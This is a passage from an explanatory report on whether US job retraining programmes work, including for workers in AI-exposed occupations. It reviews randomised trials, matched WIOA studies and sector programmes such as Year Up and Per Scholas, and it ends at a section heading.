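The trainee largely chooses her own training and bears most of the risk of choosing badly. The Nation's *When Workplace Training Programs Actually Hinder Workers* criticised the similar voucher system under WIA because states approved the schools but did not monitor whether they delivered what they promised students.

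A worker's participation ends once she has gone 90 days without using any service. The state then checks whether she has work in the second and fourth quarters after that. These figures are useful for running a job centre, but they can't show whether she would have found the same job without the course.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

People usually enter training at a low point, because losing a job or having hours cut is what sends them to the job centre. Many would recover much of their income without help. Economists call the fall in earnings just before entry Ashenfelter's dip, after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s. These invented quarterly earnings for two claims clerks show the problem:

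| | Two years before | Quarter of entry | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who trains | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,600 |
| Similar clerk who doesn't | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,300 |

The effect of the course is the difference between the two clerks' earnings at the end, which is $300 a quarter, or $1,200 a year. Comparing the first clerk's earnings before and after the course is misleading, because they rise by $6,600 when measured from the quarter of entry but fall by $1,400 when measured from two years earlier.

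Actual WIOA records also show why trainees' outcomes need to be compared with those of people who didn't train. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* scores each person's outcome on an index that combines wages with how routine the new work is. The outcome was positive in 61% of cases with training and 58% of cases without. The paper suggests that the wage gains may largely reflect people recovering from a temporary setback.

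Even the three-point gap may not be an effect of training, because the two groups differ in other ways. People who apply for a course may be more determined than those who don't, or have a partner whose wage can pay the rent. Caseworkers may favour applicants who look likely to finish and find work, since their centre has to report how many do. These differences make training look better than it is. But caseworkers are also supposed to reserve training for people who can't find good work without it, which makes it look worse.

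Random assignment removes the selection problem. If 1,000 eligible people apply for 500 places and a lottery decides who gets one, the two groups should be about equally determined and likely to recover on their own. Any later difference in employment beyond what chance would produce comes from the offer. Researchers compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they attended, because dropping the no-shows would bring the selection problem back. If the offer raises average earnings by $1,000 and 80% of people take it up, the gain per person who attends is $1,250.

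Even when a lottery assigns places, chance differences between the groups can hide a small effect. With 500 people in each group, about half of them in work, the margin of error on the difference in employment is about six percentage points either way. A programme that truly adds two points would often appear to have no effect or even to reduce employment. Detecting a two-point effect reliably would take nearly 10,000 people in each group, which is why reviewers pool the results of many trials.

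When places aren't assigned by lottery, researchers can match each trainee with someone who didn't train but has the same age, sex, schooling, local job market and earnings over the previous few years. This accounts for the dip in earnings before training, provided both people's earnings fell in the same way for similar reasons. It can't account for determination or anything else missing from the records. Still, *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), a review of 207 studies of active labour market programmes, found that the average effects from experiments were not very different from those of other designs. This is some reassurance about matching in general, though a particular matched study can still be wrong.

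### The average of 56 trials

The most direct evidence on American programmes is *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and the economist Maxim Massenkoff, which Anthropic published in August 2026. It combines 56 randomised US studies and also considers experiments from Europe. On average, the offer of a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person offered a place. The government recovered more than half of its spending through extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall. Work Shift, a news service on education and work, gives slightly lower averages from the full report, of about two percentage points and $800 a year.

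Massenkoff works for Anthropic, an AI company with a stake in what governments believe about job losses from AI. The review concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, whereas an AI company might prefer to show that retraining can repair the damage. Anthropic's model Claude Opus extracted the studies' features and results for the meta-analysis, so the extraction is worth checking for errors, but most of the findings fit with older reviews compiled by hand.

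The training took six months on average, according to Work Shift, and prepared people for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. Most of the trainees were young or had low incomes, so probably few resembled a claims clerk with ten years' experience and a mortgage. The review also covers only stand-alone job training and leaves out apprenticeships and community colleges. *Workforce Development in the United States* (Holzer, 2026) lists both among the country's most important kinds of workforce development. The review's averages therefore describe only one route to new skills and don't show what adult education in general can do.

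For every 100 people offered a place, on average two or three more have jobs than would have otherwise. The total cost is $1.3 million, and the group's combined earnings rise by about $100,000 a year. If each extra job pays $30,000, those jobs account for $60,000 to $90,000 of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from getting a few more people into work, and pay hardly rises for the rest. This helps people who have struggled to get hired at all. It does much less for experienced American workers who have lost good jobs, because most of their loss comes from lower pay in their next job.

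### The sum for one trainee

Whether a gain of $1,000 a year justifies $13,000 depends on how long it lasts. A dollar earned in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so economists discount later gains. At a rate $r$, a gain of $G$ a year for $n$ years is worth

$$G \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-n}}{r}$$

With a discount rate of 3%, the sum comes out like this:

| The gain lasts | Value of $1,000 a year | After the $13,000 cost | Value of $800 a year | After the $13,000 cost |
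|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $4,580 | −$8,420 | $3,660 | −$9,340 |
| 20 years | $14,880 | +$1,880 | $11,900 | −$1,100 |

A gain of $1,000 a year has to last about 17 years to cover the cost, and a gain of $800 has to last nearly 23. The review's finding that governments recover more than half their spending also appears to depend on lasting gains, since half of $13,000 is more than a trainee would earn in extra wages over five years.

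Trials rarely follow people for that long, and the longer follow-ups have produced mixed results. Job Corps, a federal programme for disadvantaged young people, takes about 12% of the federal training budget, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Lessons from Employer Power and Employee Skills*. The programme raised earnings at first. After four years most trainees showed no detectable benefit, but those who joined at ages 20 to 24 had a long-run earnings gain of 7.3%.

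The calculation is different for the trainee, who doesn't pay the $13,000 but may give up wages while studying. If the clerk could start a job at $34,000 immediately, six months of full-time training would cost her $17,000 in lost pay, more than the present value of an extra $1,000 a year for 20 years. For someone with no job offers, the lock-in effect is close to zero. A course that is worthwhile for someone who has been unemployed for two years can therefore be a poor choice for someone laid off last week.

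### Reviews from other countries

Card and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They reviewed 207 studies from many countries, containing 857 estimates. About half of the estimates are for training, and the rest are for job search help, subsidised jobs and mixtures of these. Programmes typically raised employment by 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year after they ended, 3 to 5 points one to two years after, and 5 to 12 points after that. For comparison, the employment rate is about 10 points higher among American men with a two-year college degree than among those who only finished high school.

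The growth in effects over time came mainly from training and subsidised jobs in private firms. Job search help had similar effects in the short and long run, while subsidised public sector jobs had little effect or even did harm. This is roughly what one would expect if training teaches something and job search help only speeds up the search. Evaluators who stop after a year can therefore reject a course whose benefits would have appeared later.

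These figures probably differ from the American ones partly because of where the programmes ran. Only 57 of the 857 estimates are for the United States, compared with 253 for Germany and 115 for Denmark. Nearly all the participants in the German-speaking countries came from the unemployment insurance system, which typically assigns people to a programme and makes attendance a condition of their benefit. American programmes more often recruit volunteers with low incomes or little work history. The most encouraging figures, which are for effects more than two years out, also have the least evidence behind them, since only 16% of the estimates cover that period.

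Effects were larger for women and the long-term unemployed, and smaller for young people and older workers. They were also larger for programmes that ran during recessions, particularly short recessions. This may be because people who train when jobs are scarce miss fewer job offers. The pattern is a reason to expand training during recessions, but it may not hold if automation causes a lasting loss of jobs.

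All these estimates compare participants with non-participants, so they don't measure a programme's effects on other people. If a newly trained clerk gets a payroll job that an untrained applicant would otherwise have had, the result counts as a success even though the town has no more people in work. Card and colleagues note that research on these wider effects is scarce. Few of the studies report what the programme cost.

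A smaller review for the Inter-American Development Bank, *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (Busso, Cristia and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to the situation of displaced workers because it left out programmes that offered only job search help or subsidies and those aimed only at young people. The 40 remaining programmes typically lasted six months, but ranged from a nine-day soft skills course for women in Jordan to two years of classes and an internship in Germany. On average, they raised employment by 2.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 to 4 points, and wages by 0.08 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely wages are spread. If the standard deviation were $20,000 a year, the wage gain would be $1,600.

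The employment figure from the bank's review is nearly the same as the one from the American trials, although the review covers a quite different mix of countries and methods. Other reviews also find small gains. Shiferaw, Dolfin and Streke (2024) pooled 191 evaluations of programmes for people with low incomes in the United States and Canada and found "modest-sized" effects. A British review by What Works Growth (2016) describes the effect of adult training on earnings and employment as positive but modest.

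Results vary widely between programmes. Busso and colleagues estimate that real differences between programmes, rather than chance, account for 82% of the variation in employment effects and 98% of the variation in wage effects. Courses in technical skills did better than those that taught only soft skills, though only three programmes were of the soft-skills kind. Courses from private providers raised employment more than those from public agencies, which had no effect on average. Programmes run by charities and international bodies also did better on employment than government ones, but they were much smaller, with an average of 339 trainees compared with 2,545, which may have made them easier to run well.

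These comparisons include too few programmes to isolate a cause. For example, most of the long programmes combined classes with an internship and many of the short ones didn't, so these data can't show whether length or work experience made the difference.

### Low-paid adults and dislocated workers

The WIA studies can separate dislocated workers from people in the adult stream, two groups that the international averages combine. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, by Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, used records of workers and their employers in two states to compare people who received WIA training with similar people who didn't. Over the three years after registration, training produced moderate gains in employment and earnings for people in the adult stream but no gains for dislocated workers.

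Carolyn Heinrich and other researchers also found sizeable gains in data from twelve states. According to The Nation, women who took part in WIA earned nearly $2,400 a year more as a result, or about 26% of average earnings, and men about $1,700 more, or 15%. Those percentages imply average earnings of only about $9,000 for women and $11,000 for men. An extra $2,000 a year is a lot for people on such incomes, but it would recover about a sixth of the loss for a worker whose pay has dropped from $48,000 to $36,000.

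Several factors probably explain why dislocated workers gain less. They can often find a job quickly, so they lose more wages by studying. They already have a work history to show employers, whereas a certificate may be the first thing a long-term unemployed applicant has to offer. And the few months of training a voucher pays for can't replace what they learned in ten years with one employer.

The gains for adults are less certain than the matched studies suggest. In 2008 the US Department of Labor commissioned a randomised trial, the WIA Gold Standard Evaluation. Abt Associates' *How to Help More Americans Get Jobs and Earn More* describes the trial's locations as representative. A lottery gave some applicants access to everything WIA offered, including training vouchers. Others could get help from staff but no WIA money for training, and the rest could use only basic services such as job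 listings. The trial could therefore measure the effect of staff help separately from the effect of being offered a voucher.

The first results covered 15 months, which is too short to judge a course that takes up much of that time. But the Roosevelt Institute reports that WIA training also had little effect on earnings or employment after 30 months. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, took the trial as proof that the main federal training programmes don't work. In *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, it accused the Department of Labor of burying the results by releasing them on election day in 2016.

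People who lost the lottery for a WIA voucher could still enrol in a college and pay with a Pell grant or their own savings, and some did. The trial therefore shows what the vouchers added in a country that already had other ways to pay for courses. It is weaker evidence of what training does for someone who would otherwise have had none. A policymaker deciding whether to fund more vouchers still needs to know what they add, and the trial's results on that were discouraging.

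### Whether low funding explains the weak results

Defenders of retraining attribute the programmes' small effects to low spending. Most people who enter WIOA programmes get no training, and those who do often get a short course. In a proposal for The Hamilton Project, Jacobson and colleagues blamed policy for failing to support the long courses with high returns. They wanted more help for community colleges and better incentives for students to finish.

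If a year of schooling raises earnings by about 10%, six months should raise them by about 5%, or $1,000 for someone who earns $20,000. That is the average gain in the American trials. By this rough standard, job training raises earnings about as much as school does over the same length of time, and the gains are small because the courses are short.

The trials in Roodman and Massenkoff's review tested actual training, at $13,000 a place, and still found small average gains, which makes light services a less likely explanation for weak results. Spending more does not guarantee larger gains either. Job Corps provides months of teaching and usually a place to live, yet most of its trainees were no better off after four years. Busso and colleagues found that courses of more than 480 hours raised wages by about as much as shorter ones, although they had wage results for only seven long programmes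 and the estimate is very imprecise. Sector programmes have sometimes raised earnings several times as much as ordinary training, so what a programme teaches and whom it admits must matter as well as its budget.

Whether the United States spends too little on retraining depends on which programmes are counted. Fortune (2026) reports that federal agencies spend over $230 billion a year on more than 150 education and workforce programmes, with no common strategy. It is fair to ask why so much money achieves so little, though the total includes general education, and WIOA programmes receive only a few billion dollars of it. Moving money between programmes might pay for longer courses without increasing the total budget, but agreeing on which programmes to cut could be difficult.

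The cost of raising earnings would limit what even a generously funded programme could achieve. In the trials, it cost about $13,000 to raise a worker's earnings by $1,000 a year. Jacobson and colleagues' estimate of the cost of restoring lost pay works out at a similar $14,000, including wages lost during training. At the trials' rate, making up a loss of $12,000 a year would cost $156,000 per worker, assuming that gains kept rising in proportion to spending. A government could pay that for a few people, but if a large employer closed, the government would have to choose between fully retraining some of the staff and making a small improvement for all of them.

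## Retraining workers from jobs exposed to automation and AI

The trials and reviews mostly combine trainees from all kinds of jobs, so they can't show whether retraining works for people whose old jobs could be automated. Two studies of WIOA records address this question but seem to disagree. One finds large pay gains for people who trained after leaving jobs exposed to AI, while the other finds that WIOA rarely moved people out of routine work.

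### Trainees compared with jobseekers

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, collected records of 1.6 million periods of training under WIOA or WIA that ended between 2012 and 2023. Only about a fifth had complete occupation codes, and the main analysis covers 108,215 periods. For each of these, the records give the trainee's previous occupation, the one they trained for and the one they worked in afterwards.

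The measure of AI exposure dates from 2018 and scores how well machine learning could do an occupation's tasks. Occupations above the median count as highly exposed. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the largest groups in the most exposed fifth, while the least exposed fifth included warehouse labourers, forklift drivers and packers. The workers in the study had lost their jobs for various reasons. In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), Karen Ni, one of the researchers, gives the example of a regional office shutting down. The study therefore covers workers from occupations that AI could affect, but few of them had lost a job to AI.

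Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with someone who received only job search help. Both had to have left the programme in the same year and to have come from the same broad group of occupations, with similar AI exposure. The researchers then looked for the closest available match on age, sex, education, location and several other characteristics. These are the differences in earnings over the three quarters after people left the programme, in 2010 dollars:

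| Trainees | Gain per quarter | As a share of earlier pay |
|---|---|---|
| From highly exposed jobs | $1,466 | 13% |
| From less exposed jobs | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aiming at highly exposed jobs | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aiming at less exposed jobs | $2,272 | 24% |

Hyman and colleagues report that people who trained for AI-intensive work gained $1,039, which is 29% less than the $1,466 for everyone who came from an exposed job, whatever they trained for. They gained 54% less than people who trained for less exposed jobs. Some of this gap may come from who chose which course, since those who trained for exposed jobs had earned more to begin with.

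"AI-intensive" here means only highly exposed to AI, as general office work is, so the lower gains don't show that courses in using AI pay badly. They suggest that a displaced office clerk may do better to train for a different kind of work than for another office job. Ni cautiously draws the same conclusion in the Harvard Gazette interview, but warns against extending it to everyone, because most of the trainees had low incomes and job centres differ widely in the training they offer.

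### How far to trust the gains

A gain of $1,466 a quarter is nearly $5,900 a year, about six times the average in the randomised American trials. Some of the gain is probably due to selection, because caseworkers judge who will benefit from training. Hyman and colleagues argue that the choice is partly a matter of chance because caseworkers decide who gets training, but the records don't identify individual caseworkers, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient ones with strict ones.

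Reassuringly, trainees and their matches had earned almost the same, to within $100 a quarter, in the three quarters before they enrolled, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings. But nine months is a short history, given that the Pennsylvania workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they lost their jobs. Trainees from exposed jobs were also more likely than their matches to have some work when they enrolled (30% compared with 20%).

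The figures also leave out the lock-in effect, because the comparison begins only when each person leaves the programme. Trainees from exposed jobs spent about five quarters in it, and the people they were matched with spent about three, so the figures don't count what the trainees could have earned in the extra six months.

Hyman and colleagues trust the differences between groups more than the gains themselves, because any selection that affects both groups equally cancels out. If trainees would have earned $800 a quarter more than their matches even without training, the true gains would be $666 for people from exposed jobs and $1,145 for the others. The gap would still be $479, but the exposed group would have gained 42% less rather than 25% less, so the dollar gap is more reliable than the percentages.

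### The revised estimates

A revised version of the paper, distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, extends the data to 2024 and covers 1.9 million periods of training. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. Trainees from less exposed jobs had high gains throughout.

The $2,900 estimate better reflects the present, because the earlier $1,470 includes years when training helped this group much less. But it also needs more caution, because it comes to $11,600 a year, almost as much as the $12,000 a worker loses when annual pay falls from $48,000 to $36,000. The selection problem also remains, since the comparison group is still people who received only job search help. The increase over time is more credible than the size of the estimate, unless caseworkers also changed whom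 they approved for training.

Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more programmes teaching skills that complement AI. In other WIOA records, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* found that lorry driving was the most common occupation after training, with 16% of trainees. Registered nurses made up another 5%, and licensed practical nurses nearly 5%. All three jobs require a licence. Job search help alone doesn't qualify people for one, which may be why training did more for these workers.

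### The AI Retrainability Index

Some workers move into more exposed jobs and earn more there. To find out where this happens, Hyman and colleagues built an AI Retrainability Index. For each move from occupation $i$ to occupation $j$, the score is essentially

$$\text{change in AI exposure}_{ij} \times M(\text{change in pay}_{ij})$$

Both changes are relative to the trainees' matches. $M$ rescales the pay changes so that the worst becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. The index then combines the scores for all the moves out of an occupation. The moves in this table are ones that trainees made, but the numbers are invented:

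| Move | Change in AI exposure | Rescaled change in pay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal to insurance claims clerk | +0.8 | 0.5 | +0.40 |
| Nursing assistant to registered nurse | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Customer service representative to lorry driver | −1.2 | 0.7 | −0.84 |

Only three of the 23 broad occupation groups had a positive index: law; computing and mathematics; and arts, design and media. Healthcare support, which includes nursing assistants, ranked 20th. Office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives, ranked 22nd.

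Retraining can succeed despite a low rank. A nursing assistant who qualifies as a registered nurse is a clear success for a programme, but adds almost nothing to the index because AI exposure hardly changes. A positive index does not prove that people earned more, because $M$ is never negative and a move into more exposed work scores above zero even if pay falls. A paralegal who becomes a claims clerk may also soon see AI change their job again.

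Hyman and colleagues count an occupation as "AI retrainable" if its trainees, on average, did at least as well on pay as matched workers and moved to work at least as exposed to AI. About 26% of occupations qualify with the 2018 exposure score and 39% with a newer score for language models. Among occupations already highly exposed, only 21% to 23% qualify, partly because their workers have less room to move to more exposed work.

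### WIOA as a whole

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (May 2026), Jacobs and Jordan Canedy study everyone who got help from WIOA staff, not only the roughly 5% who received training. Where the 23 million records were complete enough to tell, 27% of people returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA helps people on low incomes recover some pay but rarely makes them less vulnerable to automation.

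They measure vulnerability by how routine the work is, because computers mainly replaced routine tasks in the years they study. They chose not to use AI exposure because, they argue, it doesn't show whether AI helps workers or replaces them, and AI had barely affected jobs before 2023. They add that exposure is concentrated in well-paid fields where WIOA rarely places people. This last reason is hard to reconcile with Hyman and colleagues' data, in which the most exposed fifth of occupations supplied more trainees than any other fifth. The choice of exposure score probably explains the conflict, since the 2018 score mostly reflects routine office tasks.

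Their Retrainability Index gives each person a score between −1 and 1:

$$I = 0.5\,\Delta W - 0.25\,\Delta C - 0.25\,\Delta M$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in pay, $\Delta C$ is the change in how much of the work is routine cognitive tasks, such as data entry, and $\Delta M$ is the same for routine manual tasks. Both task measures run from 0 to 1. Pay is on a nearly logarithmic scale, so a given percentage rise counts about the same at any wage.

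Suppose a claims clerk who earned $10,000 a quarter trains as a lorry driver and earns $11,000. If the pay scale runs from $100 to $30,000 a quarter, and with invented task scores, the sum is:

| | Before | After | Change | Weight | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.807 | 0.824 | +0.017 | +0.5 | +0.008 |
| Routine cognitive tasks | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.050 |
| Routine manual tasks | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.25 | −0.075 |
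| **Total** | | | | | **−0.017** |

The clerk earns $4,000 a year more and has left a job that AI could largely take over, but the index counts the move as a slight failure. The clerk's pay would have to rise by about a third, to $13,300 a quarter, for the score to reach zero.

On average, trainees' pay rose more than that of people without training, but their work seems to have become slightly more routine, perhaps because so many became drivers. The published averages are +0.17 for pay, +0.02 for routine cognitive tasks and +0.06 for routine manual tasks, which give a score of about 0.06. The published scores add up only if a positive task figure means more routine work, although one passage of the paper describes the task figures as improvements.

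### People missing from the records

Jacobs and Canedy could calculate this score for only about 1% of the records, because most lack an occupation code from before or after the programme. Their state figures imply that Mississippi alone supplied more than a third of the usable records. They reweighted the sample to resemble all participants in age, education, income and other characteristics, but not by state, so the results may partly reflect outcomes in Mississippi.

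A second version of the index uses the person's industry instead of their occupation and covers nearly half of the records. On it, 58% of people with training had a positive score, compared with 48% of those without. But the industry version is a poor guide to how routine a person's own job is. When people changed industry, the difference between the two industries explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in how their tasks changed.

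Both versions leave out people with no recorded earnings after the programme, which makes WIOA look better than it is. For example, if 100 people finish, 60 have later earnings and 36 of those score above zero, the success rate is 60%. If the other 40 found no work, it should be 36%. Jacobs and Canedy expect a bias in this direction and think it also hides part of older workers' disadvantage. Even without counting those who never returned to work, the share with a positive score falls from 65% at ages 20 to 24 to 47% at ages 60 to 64.

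Hyman and colleagues' sample has a similar gap, since it includes only people with earnings in all three quarters before and after the programme. But the rule applies to trainees and their matches alike, so the bias could go either way. For example, if training gets weaker candidates into low-paid jobs, their earnings lower the trainees' average and make the gain look too small. When the researchers added people with no earnings in some quarters, the results hardly changed.

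### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different people. The 27% and 45% are for all WIOA participants, nearly all of whom received no training. Among the trainees Hyman and colleagues studied, only a small share returned to the same detailed occupation. WIOA can therefore raise the pay of the few people it trains even if most participants stay in the kind of work they came from.

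The studies also define success differently. A customer service worker who becomes a lorry driver is less exposed to AI, but may do more routine manual work. A factory worker who becomes a programmer leaves routine work for one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that such a move can count as a success on their index even though it increases the worker's exposure to AI. A counsellor who relied on the index could therefore steer people towards the jobs that AI is most likely to change next.

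Jacobs and Canedy also matched about 64,500 trainees with similar people who hadn't trained, and found that training lowered the score by 0.009. Registered apprenticeships, in which an employer hires the trainee from the start, raised it by 0.038, although that estimate comes from fewer than 1,500 pairs. The result for training in general is harder to reconcile with a 13% pay gain, but on the pay scale in the example above, that gain adds only about 0.011 to the score, and a small increase in routine tasks would cancel it. The matching was also rough, because few people without training resembled the trainees and the researchers had to use many of them more than once.

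Hyman and colleagues' study is the better guide to whether training raises pay, because it measures pay directly and matches people more closely. Jacobs and Canedy's study is more useful for judging WIOA as a response to automation, because it shows how few people the programme trains.

### Tight and slack labour markets

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains came mostly from the latest years, when employers were struggling to fill jobs. They suggest that in a tight labour market, firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject, and a certificate helps them tell which of these can do the work. In a slack market, the same applicants might not get an interview even with a certificate.

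This conflicts with the review by Card and colleagues, in which programmes did better in recessions. Hyman and colleagues link this result to the view that employers can be choosier when jobs are scarce. If 50 people apply for each vacancy, those without training may have no chance, so a course makes more difference. In a boom, untrained people find work too, which narrows the gap between them and people who took a course.

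The two findings may partly describe the same people. Hyman and colleagues group trainees by the year they left the programme. Those from exposed jobs had spent over a year in it on average, which means that many who left in 2021 had enrolled during the pandemic slump of 2020. They gave up few job offers while they trained, then looked for work when employers were short of staff. The larger effects that Card and colleagues found in short recessions would fit this pattern. Training may therefore help most when people enrol during a slump and finish after it ends.

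Hyman and colleagues' revised estimates also weaken the case that tight labour markets explain the higher gains. If labour shortages were the main reason, trainees from less exposed jobs should have benefited too, but their gains were already high before 2020. The data cover only 2012 to 2024, a period with just one sharp downturn, which was unusual.

The share of participants with a positive score peaked at 65% in the 2020 programme year and fell to 48% in 2023. Jacobs and Canedy interpret this as a sign that outcomes depend on demand for workers. But most of these participants had no training, so the yearly figures don't show how the gain from training changed. If untrained participants do worse while trainees do as well as before, that gain rises even as the overall share falls.

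If AI displaced many office workers at once, they would compete for the same vacancies, and demand for staff might not recover as it did after the pandemic. None of these estimates covers such a slump. The $2,900 a quarter comes from years when drivers and nurses were in short supply, and it would probably shrink if several times as many displaced clerks trained for those jobs.

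## Programmes run with employers, and the difficulty of copying them

Organisers of sector programmes find employers who can't fill their vacancies, then train people for those jobs. A jobseeker with a WIOA voucher, by contrast, picks a course and finds out only after finishing it whether anyone wants to hire her. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff's review found that a few sector programmes had raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, compared with an average of about $800 for job training. But attempts to copy these programmes have often failed.

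### How a sector programme works

Most sector programmes begin with an intermediary, typically a local charity. According to a US Department of Labor paper, the intermediary recruits employers and a training provider, often a community college, finds out which skills the employers need, and sets guidelines for the course. The partners look for jobs that don't require a bachelor's degree, pay enough to keep a worker out of poverty, and are hard to fill. Healthcare, IT and manufacturing are common choices. The industry matters a great deal, because even an excellent course can't raise someone's pay much if it leads to a badly paid occupation.

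Employers help to write the syllabus, but an outside programme does the training. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that firms provide too little training in skills that other firms also want, because a firm that trains an IT technician may lose her to a competitor. The programme can teach those skills instead, but if it tailors the course too closely to one employer, its trainees will struggle to find work elsewhere. Most programmes therefore aim for a certificate that the whole industry recognises.

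These programmes screen applicants, which keeps out people who are likely to drop out and gives employers some confidence in those who finish. WorkAdvance, a programme model that four charities tested, required reading and maths at a level between the sixth and tenth grades (roughly ages 11 to 16), or in some cases a high school diploma. Some applicants also had to pass a drug test. All applicants had to attend interviews and other sessions before enrolling, which probably discouraged the less motivated.

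These programmes teach both job skills and workplace skills, such as preparing for interviews. Per Scholas, a charity in New York, teaches IT for 15 weeks. Year Up, which takes 18- to 24-year-olds, provides about six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, often at a large company. Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people through one to three years at a community college, mainly for healthcare jobs such as nursing.

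Support during the course helps people finish it. Year Up typically pays trainees $150 a week during the classes and $220 during the internship, according to Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, an evidence summary that also covers Year Up. Staff then introduce trainees to employers and vouch for them. This may matter most for people with no contacts in the industry, or whom employers would overlook because of their race or lack of a degree. WorkAdvance staff also tried to stay in touch with workers and their employers after hiring, so they could help with a difficult supervisor or a family crisis before the worker lost the job.

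### What the trials found

Katz and colleagues compare four randomised evaluations with a total of 6,465 participants. More than three quarters of the participants were Black or Hispanic, and most had no college degree. Except in Project QUEST, most were out of work when they applied. The gains in the table are the average differences between everyone who won a place and everyone who lost the lottery.

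| Evaluation | Participants | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | over 2,500 | 14% | 12% in years 6–7 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | 1,014 | 29% | no longer follow-up |
| Project QUEST | under 450 | slight loss | 15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | over 2,500 | 39% | 34% in year 5 |

Per Scholas took part in two of these evaluations and raised second-year earnings in both, by 35% for people who joined around 2004 and 26% for those who joined around 2012. The other WorkAdvance providers had mixed results, and one, St. Nick's Alliance, hardly raised earnings. Project QUEST's trainees earned slightly less than the control group for two years, because most were still studying, but 21% more in the sixth year.

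*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used federal tax records to follow people from these and other trials. Year Up raised earnings by an average of $9,627 a year, in 2025 prices, between two and five years after enrolment. Per Scholas raised them by $8,747 in its earlier trial, with a margin of error of about $4,900 either way.

Unlike ordinary training, sector programmes raise earnings mainly by leading to better-paid jobs, which is closer to what experienced displaced workers need. WorkAdvance raised employment by about five percentage points in the second year. That effect had disappeared by the fifth and sixth years, but the earnings gain remained. Year Up raised the share of people earning at least $15 an hour from 15% to 46% a year and a half after the lottery.

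The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews evidence for policymakers, was much less favourable in 2021. It reported that Project QUEST had no effect on earnings and that Year Up had only a short-term effect. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* objects that the Clearinghouse looked at Project QUEST's results only in years three, five and seven, ignored effects that narrowly missed its threshold for statistical significance, and left out the latest follow-ups. Those follow-ups resolve most of the doubts about Year Up. The size of Project QUEST's gains is less certain, because its trial was much smaller and Brookings counts its results for years ten and eleven as significant only by a looser standard.

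### Why the gains are so large

Sector programmes move people into better-paid industries. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in its target industries after two years, and at Per Scholas the share rose by more than 40 percentage points. At Year Up, the share working in a target occupation rose from 18% to 46%.

Chetty and colleagues estimated Year Up's effect for each site and year, including those without a lottery. They used the tax records of similar people who hadn't enrolled to predict what trainees would have earned without the programme. When they tested this method against 37 randomised trials, its typical error was about $2,100 a year. Year Up raised earnings by about $3,000 a year where fewer than 31% of participants got a full-time job in the target industry within four months of finishing, and by about $10,200 where at least 80% did.

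Year Up's syllabus is much the same everywhere, so differences in what it teaches can't explain that gap. But successful sites may have had more capable trainees or stronger local job markets. Chetty and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, errors in their method could account for 88% of the link with placement. Chetty also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in their success.

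About 90% of Year Up participants changed jobs within five years, and those who did still earned $5,762 a year more than predicted. The gains therefore can't have come only from getting people into one generous company. Participants must have taken with them something other employers value, such as skills, work experience or a certificate.

Sector programmes lead many more people to earn certificates. At Per Scholas, the share of people with a certificate relevant to the industry rose from 8% to 54%. The trials can't show how much the certificates contribute on their own, because trainees also receive teaching and introductions to employers. Two WorkAdvance providers, Towards Employment in Ohio and Madison Strategies in Tulsa, at first tried to place many people in jobs straight away, but later trained more of them first. Katz and colleagues see suggestive evidence in the results that training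 was crucial. The evidence isn't stronger because staff at these new programmes were also gaining experience at the time.

### Whom the results apply to

Screening doesn't bias these trials because it takes place before the lottery. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme, 300 pass the screen, and a lottery gives 150 of them a place. The 150 who lose passed the same screen as the winners, so comparing the two groups gives a fair estimate of the programme's effect on people who pass.

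The trial can't show what the programme would do for the 700 applicants who didn't pass the screen. Arnold Ventures (2021) warns that Year Up's effects, similarly, may not apply to young adults who don't meet its entry criteria. If the programme in the trial raised earnings by $9,000 for people who pass the screen and $1,000 for those who don't, opening it to all 1,000 applicants would cut the average gain to $3,400. A government that wanted to copy the trial results would therefore have to keep the screen and find something else for the people who don't pass.

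Part of the gain may also come from screening, because it shows employers who is capable. Applicants who passed the screening but lost the lottery have no programme to tell employers that they passed, so graduates could have an advantage over them that does not come from greater skill.

### Why copies often fail

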